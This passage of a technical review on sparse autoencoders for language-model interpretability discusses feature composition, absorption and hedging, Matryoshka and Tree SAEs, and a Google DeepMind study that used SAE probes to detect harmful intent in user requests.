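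The theorem therefore doesn't cover the conditions behind Gemma Scope's question. Its SAE has no spare latents, since *m* is smaller than *M*. Gemma Scope's loss also penalizes active latents, whereas the theorem caps their number at *K* and counts only reconstruction error, so an SAE gains nothing by using fewer.

The guarantee is also weak. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to 1/*i*², the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of *m*. Peng and colleagues report that SAEs recover far more in simulations.

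### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested their theory on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million vectors from each model. At width 4,096, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different data shared between 26% and 59% of their directions.

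A match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, the same threshold used in stitching GPT-2 SAEs, so a latent that combined two perpendicular features equally would narrowly count as a match for either one. A common combination of features could also have its own latent at every width. The result is good evidence that SAE latents are more stable than many researchers had thought, but a stable latent may still be a combination of features.

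Peng and colleagues explain the less stable latents as "molecules", directions that combine several atomic features. Suppose the features are "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one latent, the SAE learns "pet" with a little of each animal mixed in. With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent covers all pets. With three, it can learn each feature separately, so one latent covers all pets again.

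They found this pattern for words starting with "a". The table gives the share of words starting with "ab" and "ap" that activated the best latent for "a" in the Gemini SAEs.

| SAE width | Latents active per text | "ab" words | "ap" words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% |

At width 2,048, other latents combined "a" with "ab" or with "ap". The general latent returned in the widest SAE, but that SAE could also use four times as many latents per text. When the researchers let the smaller SAEs use 128 latents per text as well, the dip disappeared. They concluded that the limit on active latents may be the main cause of feature splitting, which supports Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's view that L0 is important.

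The decomposition into molecules is less independent evidence, because Peng and colleagues used the latents of the widest Gemini SAE as stand-ins for the atomic features, so those latents count as pure by definition. The median similarity between latents for different "a" prefixes fell from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072, which is a better sign of separation, although the number of active latents also doubled between those widths.

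The "a" prefixes are also a hierarchy, since every word that starts with "ab" starts with "a", so their separation does not show what happens to independent features. The results from embedding models also do not show what happens at the inner layers of a language model, which Peng and colleagues suggest testing next.

### SAEs with spare latents

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) trained SAEs with more latents than there were independent features. Each feature in their toy data was present on 20% of inputs and always had size 1, and the SAEs used an L1 penalty. These conditions should favour composition, since one latent for a pair of features has a lower L1 penalty than two separate latents.

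| Toy study | True features | Latents | Independent features tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues, one latent | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Chanin and colleagues, full width | 2 | 2 | No |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, small | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, large | 50 | 25 or 50 | No |
| Bolik and colleagues, small | 10 to 100 | 8 to 100 | Yes |
| Bolik and colleagues, large | 500 to 5,000 | 20 to 10,000 | Yes |

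Bolik and colleagues gave each SAE one feature alone, then another alone, then both together. If the SAE represents the features separately, the latents active for the pair should be the ones active for either feature. In the small runs, the overlap between these two sets of latents was usually between 0.8 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match. In the large runs, the overlap was low for very narrow SAEs and high for wide ones.

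The runs with ten features are the best evidence from toy models that SAEs can leave independent features separate even when they have room to combine them. Ten features form 45 pairs, so an SAE with 100 latents has room for every feature and every pair. If it had replaced most pairs of active latents with a composed one, the overlap would have been close to zero.

An average overlap of 0.9 does not exclude some composition, since the SAE could have composed a tenth of the pairs. A high overlap also does not prove that each latent stands for one feature, because a mixed latent that fires for either feature alone or for both together would pass the test. The larger runs are less relevant because, with 500 features, a training input contains 100 of them on average, while a test input contains one or two.

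Bolik and colleagues then ran a similar test on language models, including Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They compared the latents active on a noun such as "shovel" with those active on the same noun after one or more adjectives, as in "yellow shovel". Typically 20% to 60% of the original latents switched off, and more switched off as the researchers added adjectives.

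Composition could explain this if a "yellow shovel" latent replaced the one for "shovel". Absorption would look similar, but Bolik and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause, because the losses were much the same in Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption. The model may also change how it represents the noun. In the toy data, a pair is exactly the sum of its two features, whereas a language model processes the adjective first and can build a different vector at the noun. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer. The lost-latent measure counts latents that switch off, so it cannot show whether those that switch on represent combinations.

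## Evidence in Gemma 2 and training methods meant to prevent merging

In SAEs for Gemma 2, researchers have measured feature absorption more directly than composition. Chanin and colleagues used a spelling task because a word's first letter is easy to check. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few solved examples followed by a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:", and recorded the activation vector at the word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that uses a single direction in activation space. They then compared Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents against these probes.

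None of the SAEs had first-letter latents as accurate as the probes. In SAEs with a low L0, these latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words that began with their letter. Latents in SAEs with a high L0 missed fewer of these words but fired more often on words that began with other letters.

A latent can miss a word for reasons other than absorption, so the test requires more than a miss. The researchers first collected every latent that clearly improved detection of a letter, so that separate latents for upper-case and lower-case L would not count as a failure. They then looked for words that all of these latents missed and the probe got right. For each such word, they estimated how far the model's preference for the correct letter would fall without each active latent. They counted absorption only if one latent had a far larger effect than any other and its decoder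 direction had some similarity to the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

In the "short" example, that similarity was only 0.12, about a fifth of that for the main "starts with S" latent. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. A latent can therefore take over a feature even when its decoder direction barely resembles the feature's direction, which is a problem for evaluating latents by their decoder directions alone.

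Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher in wider SAEs and in SAEs with a lower L0, with no obvious pattern across layers. The rate is probably an underestimate, because the test ignores cases where several latents absorb the feature together or the general latent fires weakly. The test also stops working after layer 17, because the model has by then moved the first-letter information to a later position. Bussmann and colleagues used the same method to measure a rate of 0.49 in a standard SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40.

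Because absorption occurs between a general feature and a special case of it, these results show that sparsity distorts latents in Gemma 2, but not that independent features merge. Researchers could use the same steps to test for composition if they had two labelled features that occur independently. They would look for inputs with both features where a third latent activates instead of the separate latents for each feature.

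### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues changed the loss so that general latents have to stay general. They put the latents in a fixed order and define nested groups. In their main SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the groups are the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536. Each group must rebuild the activation vector without help from later latents. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents, the loss is

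$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

plus a term that discourages latents from going permanently inactive. Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of group sizes.

Suppose the smallest group has a latent for "starts with S", and the latent for "short" is only added in the fourth group. In a standard SAE, the "starts with S" latent can stay off on "short" because the "short" latent supplies the "starts with S" direction. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first three reconstructions would then lack that direction, and the error would add to the loss three times. Training therefore favours keeping the "starts with S" latent on, so the "short" latent only has to add what is particular to that word.

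The argument also works for independent features. If the smallest group has latents for "blue" and "square", a later "blue square" latent cannot replace them without making the earlier reconstructions worse. However, 34,816 of the 65,536 latents belong only to the largest group, and the nested loss does not stop the SAE from composing features that first get latents there. These late latents fire less often than early ones, and composing rare features improves sparsity only slightly, so the method should still remove much of the incentive to compose.

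Bussmann and colleagues first tested Matryoshka SAEs on toy data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where a feature could occur only if its parent did. In a standard SAE with 20 latents, the latent for a parent switched off when one of its children was present. In a Matryoshka SAE of the same size, the parent latents stayed on and the decoder directions nearly matched the true features. The nested loss may not explain the whole difference, because they also adjusted the Matryoshka SAE's sparsity during training to match the true L0, and they list this setting only for that SAE. Neither SAE had spare latents for combinations of independent features.

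The table compares Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with BatchTopK SAEs. The first three rows are for SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. The last row is for a separate set with 36,864 latents and an L0 of about 32.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of activations explained | 72% | 70% |
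| Variance of decoder directions explained by a meta-SAE | 55% | 42% |

Matryoshka SAEs were also better at removing one concept without disturbing others, but they took about 50% longer to train. They did not clearly beat other SAEs on models that play only chess or Othello, where researchers can check latents against the known state of the board.

The meta-SAE score is the most direct evidence about composition among these results. Each meta-SAE had a quarter as many latents as the SAE it decomposed and used about four of them to reconstruct each decoder direction. The Matryoshka directions were harder to reconstruct from shared parts, and the gap grew with width.

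Less absorption could also produce this result. If the latents for "short", "snake" and "seven" have each absorbed "starts with S", their decoder directions share a component, and a meta-SAE can use one meta-latent for all of them. Without absorption, they would lose that shared component, and the score would fall even if "blue square" latents were as common as before. Bussmann and colleagues also found that decoder directions were less similar to their nearest neighbours in Matryoshka SAEs, but less absorption could explain that too.

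Some sharing remains, since the meta-SAE still explained 42% of the variance. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) say in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that latents in Matryoshka SAEs can still be redundant or composed. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B over seven rounds, each time carrying forward the encoder directions of the latents that mattered most for predicting the next token. This left a core of 197 latents that they could reuse in new SAEs. Because they selected latents for usefulness, a useful "blue square" latent could survive.

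### Balancing absorption against hedging

The smallest group in a Matryoshka SAE acts as a very narrow SAE, so it is prone to hedging. *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a post about a public set of these SAEs, gives a possible example from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where a latent in the smallest group seems to detect prepositions and subordinating conjunctions, but very noisily.

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues point out that hedging and absorption have opposite effects on the encoder. When a special case is present, hedging makes a general latent respond more strongly, whereas absorption makes it respond less or not at all. They therefore gave each group's reconstruction error its own weight, β, in the loss. The result is a standard SAE if only the largest group has a nonzero weight, and an ordinary Matryoshka SAE if all the weights are 1.

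They tested this on a toy model with one general feature and three special cases, using a single latent as the inner group. With no weight on the inner group, the general latent showed absorption. With a very high weight, it showed hedging. At a weight of β = 0.25, the two effects roughly cancelled, and the SAE learned nearly the true features.

For Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues used five groups, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and multiplied the weight by a constant factor from each group to the next smaller one. A factor of about 0.75, which gives the smallest group about a third of the largest group's weight, did better than both a standard SAE and an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on feature splitting, sparse probing and one test of concept removal. Higher factors did better on a second test of concept removal, which should measure the same thing, and the researchers could not fully explain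 why. They also show that a single weight per group cannot always balance the two faults for every feature. None of these tests measures composition separately.

Google DeepMind adopted Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, saying that it helps SAEs "detect more useful concepts" and resolves flaws (Google DeepMind, 2025). Those flaws could be absorption as easily as composition.

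### Penalties on decoder directions

Other methods are meant to keep latents separate by acting on the decoder. OrtSAE (Korznikov et al., 2025) penalizes high cosine similarity between decoder directions. During training, it divides the decoder into chunks and compares the directions within each chunk.

This penalty discourages composed latents that share a part, such as "blue square" and "blue circle". But if the directions for individual features are perpendicular, so are "blue square" and "red circle", and the SAE can keep both without being penalized. A similar penalty failed for this reason in the toy experiment by Anders and colleagues. Penalizing similar directions can also push apart two features that the model itself represents that way.

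*C²R* (2026) criticizes OrtSAE for penalizing similar directions uniformly, which can destroy latents for rare features too early in training. Its method, tested on Gemma 2 2B, uses decoder similarity only as a weight and scales the penalty with how strongly the latents fire. Adding this method to OrtSAE improved the results further.

Levinson's method in *MetaSAEs* penalizes a decoder direction if a meta-SAE can rebuild it easily. Training alternates between the SAE and the meta-SAE, so the meta-SAE keeps finding new shared parts as the SAE changes. If the meta-SAE rebuilds direction *dᵢ* as $\hat{d}_i$, the penalty for that latent is

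$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i-\hat{d}_i\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction gets worse. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and close to 0 for a direction unlike anything the meta-SAE has learned.

Levinson trained SAEs with 20,480 latents on GPT-2 large. The best settings lowered the average co-occurrence of latents by 7.5% and raised the reconstruction error by 9.3%. A language model scored how well descriptions of the latents fit their behaviour, and these scores rose by 7.6%, although only 51.6% of the matched latents improved. Levinson says the effect grows steadily with the strength of the penalty, but at the strongest setting co-occurrence rose by 2.6% to 3.8%. On Gemma 2 9B, the changes in co-occurrence were small and mixed. The description scores rose by 8.6% at the settings that worked best for GPT-2, but the SAEs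 had not fully converged.

Levinson measures co-occurrence with the phi coefficient, φ, and averages its absolute value over all pairs of latents. φ is zero if two latents fire independently, positive if they fire together more often than chance would predict, and negative if they do so less often. Two atomic latents for independent features therefore have a φ of zero. If the independent features *u* and *v* each occur on a tenth of inputs, and the SAE instead has latents for *u* alone, *v* alone and the pair, no two of these latents fire together. φ is then negative for every pair, and about −0.1 for the two single-feature latents.

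Undoing this kind of composition should therefore bring negative values closer to zero. But Levinson found that the method mainly reduced positive values and left the negative ones nearly unchanged. Composition can also lower the average rather than raise it. For the coloured shapes, the average is 0.2 with six atomic latents and 0.125 with nine composed ones.

The examples in *MetaSAEs* also concern a fault other than composition. In Gemma 2 9B, one latent of the ordinary SAE fired both on cookies in recipes and on cookies in web browsers, and the new method produced a separate latent for each meaning. The original latent fired on either meaning, whereas a composed latent fires when two features are present together. Separating the meanings is useful, but it is not evidence that the method has split composed latents into their component features.

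### Trees and families of features

*Tree SAE* builds the hierarchy into the SAE. A latent with a parent can fire only when its parent does. Each level of the tree, together with the levels above it, must also reconstruct the activation vector. A latent therefore cannot absorb its own parent. Composition also doesn't increase sparsity if "blue square" is a child of "blue", because two latents fire on a blue square, the same number as with separate "blue" and "square" latents. But a "blue square" latent without a parent could still replace both "blue" and "square".

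In tests on GPT-2 small with about 24,000 latents per SAE, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs. They had slightly more composition than Matryoshka SAEs but much less than TopK SAEs, and they reconstructed activations better than both. With about 6,000 latents, Tree SAEs had less composition than Matryoshka SAEs. Their main drawback is that many of their latents never fire.

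*Tree SAE* also shows why firing patterns are weak evidence of a hierarchy. One latent detected expressions of time, such as "today" and "weekdays". It was also weakly active on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for political words fired only when the time latent did. The usual criterion would wrongly treat politics as a special case of time.

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calculates when an SAE achieves a lower loss by representing a family of features with one latent. The paper calls this absorption, as when "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into a single "fruit" direction. Chanin and colleagues use the same term for a different effect, in which a specific latent fires in place of the general one.

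In their model, every child feature has the parent's direction plus a direction of its own, scaled by α. Suppose *k* children are present. Separate latents reconstruct the input exactly with a sparsity penalty of λ*k*. A single parent latent has a penalty of only λ but leaves an error of α²*k*. The parent latent is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

If α² is 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 for two children and about 0.31 for five.

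The children in this model occur independently, so the calculation describes a case in which sparsity favours merging statistically independent features. They merge because their directions overlap, and the SAE loses the information that distinguishes them. A composed latent would keep that information, but the calculation doesn't include one. When two children are present, a latent for exactly that pair would reconstruct the input perfectly with a penalty of λ. If the SAE had a latent to spare, this would give a lower loss than either option at any positive λ.

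The formula predicted the change well in all 30 synthetic settings that Zhang and colleagues checked by comparing costs directly. Trained TopK SAEs came close in 12 of 16. The evidence from a real model, Pythia-160m, is weaker. The preregistered test failed, with a correlation of +0.41 instead of the required −0.6 or lower. The researchers then developed another measure, settled its definition before applying it to new word families, and found correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers. These correlations suggest that the SAEs' decoder directions reflect word families, but they don't test the threshold itself because these SAEs have no λ.

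### Using SAEs in practice

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' requests. They compared linear probes on the activation vectors with probes that used only a few SAE latents. The hardest test used kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) that were not in the probes' training data. The SAE probes did worse on this test, although the researchers had expected them to generalize better because a probe with only a few meaningful inputs should pick up fewer accidental patterns.

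Composition could contribute to this. If an SAE has separate latents for harmful requests about different topics, such as chemistry and computers, a probe limited to a few latents will miss some of those requests. Absorption, hedging and missing features could have the same effect. Smith and colleagues also suggest that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, so the linear probe may be combining many concepts. Atomic latents would not fix that, and a probe limited to a few of them might do even worse.

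Sam Marks, commenting on the results, argued that even an SAE that perfectly decomposed the activations might not give better probes. He thought the experiment mainly tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. The team member also listed composition, absorption and failures on other tasks among the problems that had lowered their opinion of SAEs.

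The team has since given less priority to fundamental research on SAEs, as Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms, but it still releases them for others to use. The one positive result of the team's own project was that the SAE probes quickly revealed accidental patterns in the training data. A composed latent does less harm in looking for such patterns than in monitoring, because researchers can check the patterns against the data.
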